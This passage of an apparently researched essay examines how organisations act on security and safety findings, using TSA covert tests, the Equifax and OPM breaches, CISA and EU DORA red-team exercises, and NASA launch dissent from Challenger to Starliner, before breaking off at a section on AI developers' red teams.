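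The leaked figures are still poor. Police Magazine, relaying a USA Today story, reported that screeners missed bomb materials in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by red teams from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

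This time the response was quick, probably in part because of the publicity. The department reassigned TSA's acting head (Fortune, 2015), and TSA opened a training academy. The department's Inspector General, John Roth, told Congress that the result had not surprised TSA, because its own tests had shown much the same, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

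Roth's office, the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), made one recommendation after the 2015 tests and later closed it because TSA had taken corrective action, according to the office's testimony (DHS OIG, 2019). Yet *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017) again found weaknesses in both screeners and equipment. A source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark", which would be an improvement but would still mean that checkpoints failed most of the tests. A recommendation can be closed once the agency has taken the agreed action, but only another test can show whether the action worked.

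### An old gap reappears

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found a pattern much like the one Dzakovic had described in 1998. TSA had local staff and a headquarters team run the same test scenarios, expecting similar results. The results were similar for checked baggage, but at checkpoints local testers recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters team in every period GAO examined, and by more than TSA's own limit for reliable data. The exact rates are classified.

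The FAA's rules had made its field tests easier, but at TSA the scenarios were the same, so the difference must have come mainly from how people carried them out. GAO's auditors saw a local test coordinator standing at the checkpoint during tests, a routine practice that could alert screeners. A screener at another airport said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also assembled their own fake threats, which made some easier to spot than others. TSA was using the local results to report its performance to the White House budget office.

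Some leaks were more direct. In a 2009 report described by Defense Daily, the Inspector General examined a message sent over a TSA network that warned airports about covert testers and described them. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the Inspector General that it had compromised his tests.

Follow-up was slow as well. In 2015 TSA created a process that gave each serious weakness an "owner" responsible for fixing it. TSA's inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, only three of them directly about passenger or baggage screening. By September 2018 the process had resolved none of them, though a separate policy change had dealt with one. Three had waited four to seven months to get an owner. *Aviation Security* (Johnson, 2019), GAO's testimony to Congress the following June, reported that the other eight had been open for 13 to 39 months.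 TSA officials blamed changes of leadership and the complexity of some threats, and said they had used interim measures. But the process had no deadlines, so it was hard to tell whether a repair was late because it was difficult or because it had been neglected.

TSA then made most of the changes that the FAA had needed in the 1990s. GAO's web page for *Aviation Security* lists a 60-day limit for naming an owner, quarterly reviews, and a rule that missed deadlines go to a group that includes TSA's administrator. In March 2020, specially trained teams began "Index Testing", using standard test items at a sample of airports to track detection rates over time. GAO closed all nine of its recommendations.

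The public cannot tell whether detection has improved, because the rates remain secret. The DHS Office of Inspector General published *Vulnerabilities Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening Operations* in 2014. Its 2022 report, *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening*, made three new recommendations.

In the most recent known case, the process failed before TSA could begin a repair. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, published in March 2026, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari's red team had found serious weaknesses at checkpoints. His investigators questioned whether the scanners could detect threats hidden in footwear, now that a 2025 policy let passengers keep their shoes on. In September 2025 the department put a key finding under Top Secret restrictions and limited it to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders. The people who have to fix an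 exploitable flaw need to know about it, even when there are good reasons to keep it secret from others.

Cuffari issued his final report on 1 November 2025. The department had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do. Kristi Noem, then its secretary, told Congress under oath that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. Cuffari wrote on 4 March 2026 that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. The recommendations were still "open and unresolved" when Noem's successor took office later that month.

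## Equifax and the Office of Personnel Management: known flaws left unfixed

Equifax and the Office of Personnel Management suffered two of the best-known American data thefts years after their own auditors had reported serious faults. Computer security ought to be better at follow-up than airport security, because one person can often check a repair to a network in a few minutes, while checking a repair at an airport means sending people back with more fake bombs.

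Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, lost data on 148 million people in 2017. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal employment records and at the time ran most background checks for security clearances, disclosed two data thefts in 2015. CyberScoop reports that they affected some 22 million current and former federal workers, though that total also includes job applicants and relatives.

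### Three kinds of test and the path of a finding

Security staff use three main kinds of test, and people often confuse them.

| | Audit | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the organisation follow a standard or its own policy? | Which flaws in this system could an attacker use? | Could an attacker reach a valuable target, and would the defenders notice? |
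| Method | Examine records, interview staff and sample systems | Attack an agreed set of systems for a limited time, usually with the defenders' knowledge | Imitate a real attacker, usually without telling the defenders |
| Hypothetical finding | A third of servers missed their deadline for updates | Anyone can read the customer database through the login page | The team controlled the network for a month before anyone reacted |

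The same steps should follow a finding from any of them. Someone assigns it to whoever controls the faulty system, with a deadline that reflects the danger. That person fixes the fault, and somebody else tests the fix. If a repair would cost too much or break something important, a senior manager can accept the risk, preferably in writing and with a review date.

The warnings at Equifax and OPM came from auditors rather than red teams. But both organisations failed after they had received the findings, and by then it mattered little what kind of test had produced them.

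### Equifax's 2015 audit

Software makers issue patches to close security holes, and attackers study each patch to learn what it closes, so a company has to install the patch before someone uses the hole. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* reports that Equifax had no separate written policy on patching until 2015. That year, its internal auditors found a backlog of more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities. Over 1,000 of them were on systems that outsiders could reach, and the auditors rated these a medium risk or worse.

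The auditors also explained the backlog. Equifax was missing its own deadlines and had no complete inventory of its computers and software, so staff could not be sure where a vulnerable program was running. It relied on what the auditors called an "honor system", trusting the people responsible for patches to install them without checking that they had.

Equifax never carried out a follow-up audit. Several of the problems were still unfixed in 2017, including the missing inventory and the lack of a dependable check on patching.

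On 8 March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security warned companies about a critical flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. Equifax's policy allowed 48 hours to patch critical flaws. On 9 March its security staff emailed more than 400 employees about this one. The developer who knew that Equifax used Struts was not on the mailing list, and his manager, who was, did not forward the email. The company also scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the vulnerable system.

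In May, attackers used the flaw to enter a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to reach dozens of other databases. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the digital certificate it needed had expired. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), that certificate had been expired for 19 months, and more than 300 of the company's certificates had expired. Staff noticed the suspicious traffic in late July, soon after they installed a new certificate.

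The 2015 auditors could not have known about this flaw, which became public two years later, but they had described the process that would fail to deal with it. With a good inventory, the security staff could have contacted the owner of the dispute website directly instead of relying on an email to 400 people. With a check on each patch, someone would have noticed after 48 hours that the owner had not replied.

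### Reporting lines at Equifax

House and Senate investigators both looked into why nobody made the repairs. At Equifax, the chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer, while the people who installed patches worked under the chief information officer. A report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff blamed unclear lines of authority for an "execution gap" between writing security policy and carrying it out.

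In theory this arrangement gave the security staff some independence, because the executive whose systems they criticised was not their boss. The Navy's submarine security programme had the same advantage, but it answered to an official who could order a fix. At Equifax the lowest-ranking executive with authority over both security and information technology was the chief executive, who was unlikely to hear about a routine overdue patch.

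The Senate investigators also found that senior managers did not regularly attend Equifax's monthly meetings on new threats. The chief information officer told them that patching was a "lower level responsibility" six levels below him. An executive can reasonably leave individual patches to others, but he needed some way to learn that his department was thousands of patches behind, and the 2015 audit had provided one.

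Mark Begor, who became chief executive after the breach, objected to the Senate's conclusions. According to The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach*, he told the senators that a company could have a security programme, take the subject seriously and still suffer a breach. He was right that a breach alone proves very little, but the most damaging evidence in the Senate report was Equifax's own audit, written two years before the breach.

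### OPM's unauthorised systems

Unlike Equifax, a federal agency must formally assess whether a computer system meets the applicable security standards, and an official must authorise its use, before the system may operate. Esser (2015), who ran audits for OPM's Inspector General, told Congress that OPM had long had trouble with these authorisations. In 2010 his office reported incomplete and poor-quality authorisations as a material weakness, its most serious kind of finding. OPM improved, and the auditors dropped the concern in 2012. But in 2014 OPM missed the deadline for 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation.

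Those 11 made up nearly a quarter of the agency's 47 major systems and included some of its most sensitive. Two of them hosted over 65% of the systems OPM ran itself, and two others belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The Washington Times (2015) quotes Esser's warning that weaknesses in the latter two "could potentially have national security implications".

In November 2014 the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* recommended that the director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting down systems that lacked a current authorisation, but she kept them running.

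OPM gave several reasons at different times. In its reply to the audit, it promised to update the authorisations without interrupting its work, which included paying federal pensions. In 2015 it let further authorisations lapse, arguing that it was about to modernise its whole network and would then have to authorise every system again. Federal News Network reported that the Inspector General had warned of the "extreme risk" in this approach. Under Archuleta's successor, Beth Cobert, the auditors repeated the recommendation, and OPM answered that it preferred to make its own "risk-based decision" about each system, according to Fox News' *White House announces new measures to prevent cyberattacks*.

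The first reason is serious because switching off a pension system does certain and immediate harm, while a missing authorisation means only that something may be wrong. The modernisation argument is weaker because attackers could use the old network for as long as it stayed in service. The last reply is logically flawed because an authorisation is the assessment of how risky a system is, and an official without one has little basis for a risk-based decision.

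The auditors asked the director only to "consider" a shutdown, so the director could decide against it and still comply fully. It would have been more useful to demand that the director sign a statement for each system, giving the reason for keeping it on, the temporary safeguards and the date by which the assessment would be finished.

OPM disclosed the theft of about 4 million personnel records in June 2015 and the much larger theft of background investigation files in July. Archuleta resigned the day after the second disclosure. Esser blamed a "long history of systemic failures", as CIO Dive reported.

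Even then the number of unauthorised systems rose. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for 2015 counted up to 23. In 2016 the agency held an "authorization sprint" to clear the backlog, but Edwards (2016), in *Inspector General*, reported that 18 systems still had no valid authorisation that November. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management’s Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) found that the agency had done some of the sprint's authorisations haphazardly, according to Nextgov's *2 Years After Massive Breach, OPM Isn’t Sufficiently Vetting IT Systems* (2017). An agency under pressure to reduce a count of missing documents can do so by producing poor ones, and the lower count then overstates how much anyone knows about its systems.

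### What the two breaches prove

The audit that recommended OPM consider a shutdown came too late to save the background investigation files. *The OPM Data Breach*, a 2016 report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, places the theft of those files in July and August 2014, and the audit came out that November. Archuleta made a similar point to Congress, saying that the attackers were already in the network when she received the recommendation. A shutdown could still have limited later losses, since the attackers took the personnel records in December.

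The missing authorisations may not have contributed much to the breach. The auditors wrote in 2017 that lacking one "does not necessarily mean that a system is insecure", though they thought it made undiscovered weaknesses significantly more likely. The 2014 audit also found that none of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government identity card. That finding probably mattered more than the authorisation recommendation that became famous after the breach, because the attackers got in with a contractor's stolen password, which would have been much less useful if the card had been required.

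The Equifax case is stronger because the audit described the same faults that later let the attackers in. The House committee called the breach "entirely preventable". Patching the website would have blocked the route these attackers used, but Equifax had thousands of overdue patches, which left many other routes open.

Both cases also became famous because they ended in breaches. Investigators would find old warnings in any large organisation, whether or not it had been breached. The security company Cobalt found in its *State of Pentesting Report* for 2025 that its customers had resolved 48% of all the flaws its penetration testers reported and 69% of the serious ones. The median time to resolve a flaw was 67 days, although three-quarters of the organisations Cobalt surveyed aimed to fix serious flaws within 14 days.

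At that rate, almost every company will have an open finding. If a company receives ten serious findings and has an independent 69% chance of fixing each, it has only about a 2% chance of fixing all ten (0.69¹⁰). Fix rates vary, and diligent companies will do much better than this, but it is unsurprising when a breached company turns out to have ignored a serious warning.

Cobalt's customers chose to pay for its penetration tests, so organisations in general may well be slower to fix flaws. Its data also can't show whether customers left the right flaws unfixed. A team that fixes the two flaws an attacker could use and postpones eight others has done better than a team that fixes only those eight, despite a much lower completion rate.

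Testing whether slow repair leads to breaches requires comparing organisations that suffered one with organisations that did not. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan did this in 2023 by matching clients' security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that patched high-severity flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have a cyber incident as those that did not, but only about a quarter of companies patched that quickly. Those companies probably do many other things well, so patching may not explain the whole difference. The comparison does suggest that delay raises the risk of an incident, and that most companies that delay still avoid one in any given year, which may be why sensible managers keep delaying.

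### A flaw that leaders had put off

A red team can show the harm that postponing a repair would allow before a criminal exploits the flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, offers such exercises to operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes an exercise of about three months that an unnamed operator had requested.

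The team started with no inside knowledge. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the malicious files, but a security control the team had not known about blocked them. The team then searched the operator's internet-facing systems and found an old, unpatched service with a publicly known flaw. On the same server was a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands. The web shell was probably left over from an earlier programme in which outside researchers had looked for vulnerabilities, and the operator's defenders did not know it was there.

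They had already identified and reported the unpatched flaw, but nobody had fixed it. CISA concluded that the operator's leaders had "deprioritized" the repair after misjudging how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do.

The team used that server to reach the internal network, where it collected 61 private keys for logging in to other machines and a file containing a working password. About two weeks after getting in, it controlled a server that manages access to the operator's Windows computers and could reach nearly all of them from there. It did not find a way into the network that ran the physical equipment.

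The team had reported the flaw and the web shell as soon as it found them, because a real attacker could have used them at any time. After CISA issued an official notice, the defenders took the website off the public internet but left the server running. A week later they declared an incident, and over several weeks they reduced the team's access to four machines. The defenders had reported the flaw before, without result. The notice probably succeeded because it came from outside and because CISA called the flaw critical, which the defenders' managers had not believed.

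The leaders' decision may have looked reasonable when they made it. Every organisation has to postpone some repairs, and CISA chooses cases to publish because they are instructive, so they are not a random sample. Before the exercise, the leaders had only a technical description of the flaw to weigh against the cost of repairing it. The exercise then showed them that the flaw was on a server from which an outsider could take over most of the company.

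Two more recent exercises show that whether a red team got in is a poor summary of the result. CISA attacked two organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods and took full control of both networks. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one security team isolated affected machines within minutes, while the other learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards. *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026) identifies the first organisation as a water utility and the second as a government services organisation. A useful list of repairs for the second would have to begin with detection, which an audit of overdue patches would not measure.

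### The European Union's rules for financial firms

CISA's exercises are voluntary, and the operator decides what to do about the results. The European Union legally requires its most important financial firms both to undergo testing and to follow up on the results. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, calls the exercise a threat-led penetration test, but it is effectively a red-team exercise. The testers study which criminals or governments are likely to attack the firm, then use their methods against the live systems behind its critical services. Under detailed rules adopted in 2025, the attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and only a small control team inside the firm knows about it.

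Supervisors choose which firms must run tests, based on their importance to the financial system and their exposure to computer risks. Each member state may give this task to a single public authority. Otherwise, the firm's usual supervisor does it, which for the largest eurozone banks is the European Central Bank. A chosen firm must normally run a test every three years, though the authority can change the interval. The firm proposes which services to test, but the authority must approve the scope, so a bank cannot leave out its weakest system without the authority's agreement.

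After the attack, the testers and the defenders write separate accounts and go through the events together. The firm then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a remediation plan. For each weakness the plan must give:

- the root cause
- the proposed repair, its priority and when the firm expects to complete it
- the staff or department responsible
- the risk of not making the repair

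Equifax's 2015 auditors had supplied some of this, but no outsider was expecting to see the plan. OPM's Inspector General was an outside critic and published its criticism, but it could only make recommendations. A financial supervisor in the EU can order a firm to correct a breach of the rules and penalise it if it does not.

DORA requires firms to rank and remedy the problems their tests reveal, but not to repair everything the testers find. Requiring that would be unwise, since some repairs cost more than they are worth. Firms must also have internal methods for verifying that they have fully dealt with each weakness. This covers the re-test, but the firm does the checking itself. The authority also issues an attestation, mainly so that other countries' supervisors will accept the test. It certifies that the firm ran the test properly, but a customer or board member could easily mistake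 it for a certificate that the firm is secure.

The rules on testers are meant to balance knowledge of the firm against distance from it. The largest eurozone banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves and is satisfied that they have no conflict of interest, but every third test must be external. A firm tested every three years could therefore go nine years between external tests. Even when a firm uses its own testers, the intelligence about likely attackers must come from outside the firm.

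The firm still selects and pays its external testers, as firms in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment there, and if it dislikes a harsh report it can hire someone else next time. DORA's main protection against this is that the authority's own test managers follow the exercise from planning to closure, but it is hard to predict whether they will notice a lenient test. The first three-year cycle runs until 2028, and supervisors receive the results in confidence.

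## NASA launch decisions: advice against the power to stop

An engineer who finds a fault shortly before a rocket launch may have only a few hours to persuade someone to wait, whereas a bank that does badly in a red-team exercise usually has time to fix the weakness before a real attacker finds it.

NASA had no standing red team for its launches, but its safety officials and some of its contractors' engineers did a red team's work by challenging the claim that a vehicle was ready to fly. At first they could do little more than advise. After two shuttle accidents, NASA gave some of them more formal power, so there are cases from before and after the change.

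### Challenger, 1986

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. In December 1982, NASA classified this seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding that the first of the two rings in a joint had failed on an earlier flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later missions.

A constraint should hold up a launch until someone deals with the problem. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived this constraint for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor the official above him, Jesse Moore, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

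On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA. Their vice president, Robert Lund, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

The engineers worried that a cold ring wouldn't seal in time. When a booster ignites, the ring has to seal a widening gap within a fraction of a second, and cold rubber is stiff. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the 53°F flight, he had seen jet-black grease between the two rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight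 had leaked much more, but he said he couldn't quantify the danger when asked.

The flight record contained better evidence than the engineers' charts, which concentrated on flights with leaks or erosion. Only four of the 21 earlier launches in air at 61°F (16°C) or warmer had shown O-ring damage, compared with all three colder launches. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would be under 2% (35 in 2,024). The managers wanted this kind of number, although this one slightly overstates the case because investigators picked the dividing line afterwards.

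George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, the senior manager in the room, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

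Mason also made a technical argument, that rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed in tests. But Lund gave a different reason for changing his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready, he said, and that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out that five of the two boosters' six joints of this kind did not fail. The commission found that the sixth, in the right booster, failed, and all seven astronauts died.

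The engineers could not stop the launch, but their company probably could. Hardy said during the call that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the launch was unlikely to go ahead unless Thiokol's managers changed the company's answer. But Thiokol's power to stop the launch was a much weaker check because the company relied on NASA's business and had so much to lose by objecting.

The objection also never reached NASA's top officials. After an earlier call that day, a deputy at Marshall suggested alerting Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea. He did not mention the argument about the seals, which had ended minutes earlier, because he thought the issue belonged to his own level of management and had been resolved there. The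 Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Columbia, 2003

During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, and three requests went to managers by different routes. The managers did not pursue them, partly because nobody had established a formal requirement for the pictures. But the engineers needed the pictures to judge how bad the damage was, and could hardly show that the pictures were necessary without knowing that.

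Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Pictures might not have saved them, since a repair or a rescue would have been very difficult, but without pictures NASA had no reason to attempt either.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Synopsis* explains that the investigators thought the accident was unlikely to be a random event, so they also examined its context. The Board described a safety culture straining to hold together "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program", although the investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. The Rogers Commission had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, which budget cuts had left short of people, independence and authority, and NASA had supposedly fixed these problems.

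The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could do little detailed analysis of their own. They attended the meetings about the foam but did not press the engineers' concerns. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

### Technical authority

In its *CAIB recommendations* (2003), summarized on the news site Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers of them. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on his own boosters. The board also recommended that the authority have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and that the safety office have its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety.

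NASA adopted a modified version. Engineering, safety and medical officials now each have a line of authority and funding separate from the programmes they judge. A programme needs the agreement of the officials responsible for a technical requirement before departing from it. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, which goes up level by level, to NASA's administrator if necessary. The officials can therefore hold up a programme manager, but the administrator can overrule them.

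### The shuttle launch of July 2006

In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery. They were concerned about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam on the fuel tank that could break off and hit the shuttle. Spaceflight Now reported that this would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres who shared their concern and wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

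The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He had a 2010 deadline for finishing the International Space Station and retiring the shuttle, and he said NASA would have to take some risks to meet it, according to Spaceflight Now. Harwood (2006), in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*, adds that Griffin did not accept the official rating of the danger. NASA also had no better ramp ready. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little foam in similar conditions.

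O'Connor and Scolese kept their objections on the record but accepted the decision to launch. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they said they wanted the ramps redesigned first but believed the crew could return safely. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* explains that if foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could shelter on the space station until another shuttle fetched them. O'Connor and Scolese sensibly distinguished losing a vehicle from losing its crew, though the rescue shuttle would presumably have had similar ramps.

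Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, which is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. If the ramps had a 2% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, Discovery would still have had a 98% chance of coming home, but the chance of at least one loss over sixteen such flights would be 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Two people could agree on the 2% and still disagree about whether to launch if one was judging a single flight and the other the whole programme. A manager who overrules a correct warning about a risk of this size will usually see nothing go wrong, and may take the next warning less seriously. NASA had become used to foam loss in much the same way before the Columbia accident.

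The reformed process did what it could reasonably be expected to do, whether or not Griffin's decision was right. Griffin accepted the risk after hearing the objections before the launch, and he gave his reasons in public.

### Starliner, 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule gave the reforms a harder test. It launched on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a flight to the space station meant to last one or two weeks. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts should return in the capsule.

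NASA says it appointed an independent team to investigate in February 2025 and published the team's report a year later. The team conducted 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the team's finding that NASA had accepted the thruster risk before launch "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, which were uncrewed, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed their approved temperature limits.

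NASA's experts had been at a disadvantage for years, because the agency was buying a transport service rather than designing a spacecraft. The report, as quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, says that NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" or from insisting that Boeing resolve the comments they submitted. Zimmerman, a space writer who favours private enterprise, blames Boeing and thinks NASA should buy from better companies. He has a point about Boeing, but a customer that knows little about a capsule's design may not find out which company is better until astronauts are aboard. According to SpaceQ, NASA's outside safety panel has also warned that such contracts make it unclear who is accountable for safety.

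Schedule pressure made matters worse. In 41 of the 60 months before the flight, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date. NASA also wanted a second company able to carry astronauts, so that it would not depend entirely on SpaceX. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, described a widespread belief among witnesses that the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

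During the debate over the astronauts' return, the officials with technical authority felt that the programme's leaders undervalued or ignored them. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) quotes the investigators as saying it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. One interviewee recalled people asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe, the same reversal Lund described in 1986.

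NASA officials gave a milder account in 2024. The Space Review reported that the programme's manager, Steve Stich, called the discussions tense but not heated, and that officials described the decision to bring the capsule back empty as unanimous. The safety chief, Russ DeLoach, suggested there had been nothing to dissent from, since most people wanted more data. The later interviewees already knew how the flight had ended, which may have affected their memories, but several complained about the meetings without being asked. DeLoach's remark also points to a gap in the formal process, which gives people a right to dissent from a decision but does little for those under pressure for weeks before anyone makes one.

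Starliner landed without its crew in September 2024. On the way down, a different thruster failed, leaving no backup for control in that direction. One more failure would have killed anyone aboard, so the decision to keep the astronauts off looks right even though the capsule landed safely.

Technical authority probably helped secure the analysis behind that decision, but NASA also had another way to bring the astronauts home, an advantage the engineers of 1986 lacked. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Some interviewees thought that managers who had worked on the shuttle, which often had no such alternative, had assumed they must accept the risk of returning in Starliner.

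NASA was slow to follow up. It at first declared no official mishap, although the costs were about a hundred times the threshold for its most serious category, and the programme initially investigated itself. Even NASA's outside safety panel commended the agency's handling of the mission in February 2025, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. By December a panel member, the former astronaut Charlie Precourt, was saying that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had authority over the crew's return. NASA says the panel's next annual report recommended that the agency require such declarations. The report also listed what technical authority needs, including independence from cost and schedule pressure, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's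 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

Isaacman has said no crew will fly on Starliner until NASA and Boeing have corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. The next flight, planned for January 2027, will carry only cargo, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will have to wait until 2028 because of further safety redesigns.

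### Should reviewers be able to stop a launch?

Reviewers who can only advise need someone else to pass on their objections. On the night before Challenger's launch, Reinartz and Mulloy could keep Thiokol's objection at their own level, and Mulloy still thought afterwards that this had been correct. If an objection blocks a launch, someone has to overrule it before the launch can go ahead, which leaves a record of who took the risk and why.

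One argument against letting reviewers stop a launch is that programme managers will tell them less if the information could be used to stop it. Challenger offers some support, since Aldrich and Moore could have stopped that launch and heard almost nothing about the seals. But reviewers without that power can lack information too, as NASA's experts did while Boeing was designing Starliner.

Reviewers who can stop a launch may also soften their own findings. Stopping a launch is expensive and disrupts the work of hundreds of people, so a reviewer with a moderate worry may decide that it does not justify a fight and leave it out. An adviser can mention the same worry more easily because doing so does not stop the launch. Thiokol's managers went further and withdrew an objection once it was holding up a launch.

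The third difficulty is that it becomes less clear who is responsible for safety. If the safety office can stop a launch, managers may treat its signature as proof that the vehicle is safe and check less carefully themselves. Reviewers may also become too cautious, because people will blame them for an accident but rarely for a delay.

These are good reasons to keep the power narrow, but less convincing reasons to withhold it altogether, because NASA can end an unnecessary delay the next day but can't undo a launch. The same difference matters in deciding who should be able to stop the release of an AI model. This argument doesn't hold when waiting is also dangerous, as it can be for astronauts in a damaged spacecraft.

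### Between advice and a veto

An organisation can also give an objection some force without giving the reviewer the last word. The table applies three such arrangements to Challenger.

| Arrangement | How it works | Possible effect in 1986 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until answered | The launch waits until the programme answers the objection with evidence | Engineers could have compared all 24 earlier flights | The programme may give a superficial answer or wear the objector down |
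| Written overruling | A named official signs a statement accepting the risk and giving reasons | Someone at NASA would have had to justify flying below 53°F | Signing can become routine, as Mulloy's waivers did |
| Appeal to a higher body | The objector takes the case over the manager's head before launch | Aldrich or Moore would have heard from the engineers | The higher official may be under the same pressure |

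Delays, appeals and signatures work best together. A delay gives the engineers time to improve their evidence, an appeal takes that evidence to someone less committed to the launch date, and a signature records who is responsible if that person decides to go ahead. In 2006 NASA had appeals and signatures, but Griffin made the final decision and was also responsible for meeting the 2010 deadline. An appeal to someone outside the agency would have been more independent, though that person would have known less about ice-frost ramps.

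An appeal should also not depend on the objector's willingness to start one. Boisjoly opposed the launch as strongly as anyone, but he testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. Once the managers had decided, he saw no point in doing anything more. Even if Thiokol's engineers had had a formal right of appeal, he probably would not have used it that night. A rule that automatically sent any unresolved disagreement between engineers and their managers to Aldrich would not have required him to appeal.

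## AI developers' own red teams

NASA's reviewers could concentrate on the launch, because that was when a shuttle put its crew in danger. An AI model can do damage long before its release, while its developer is training, testing or using it internally. Yet most published rules about who makes decisions concern the release.

### What the teams test

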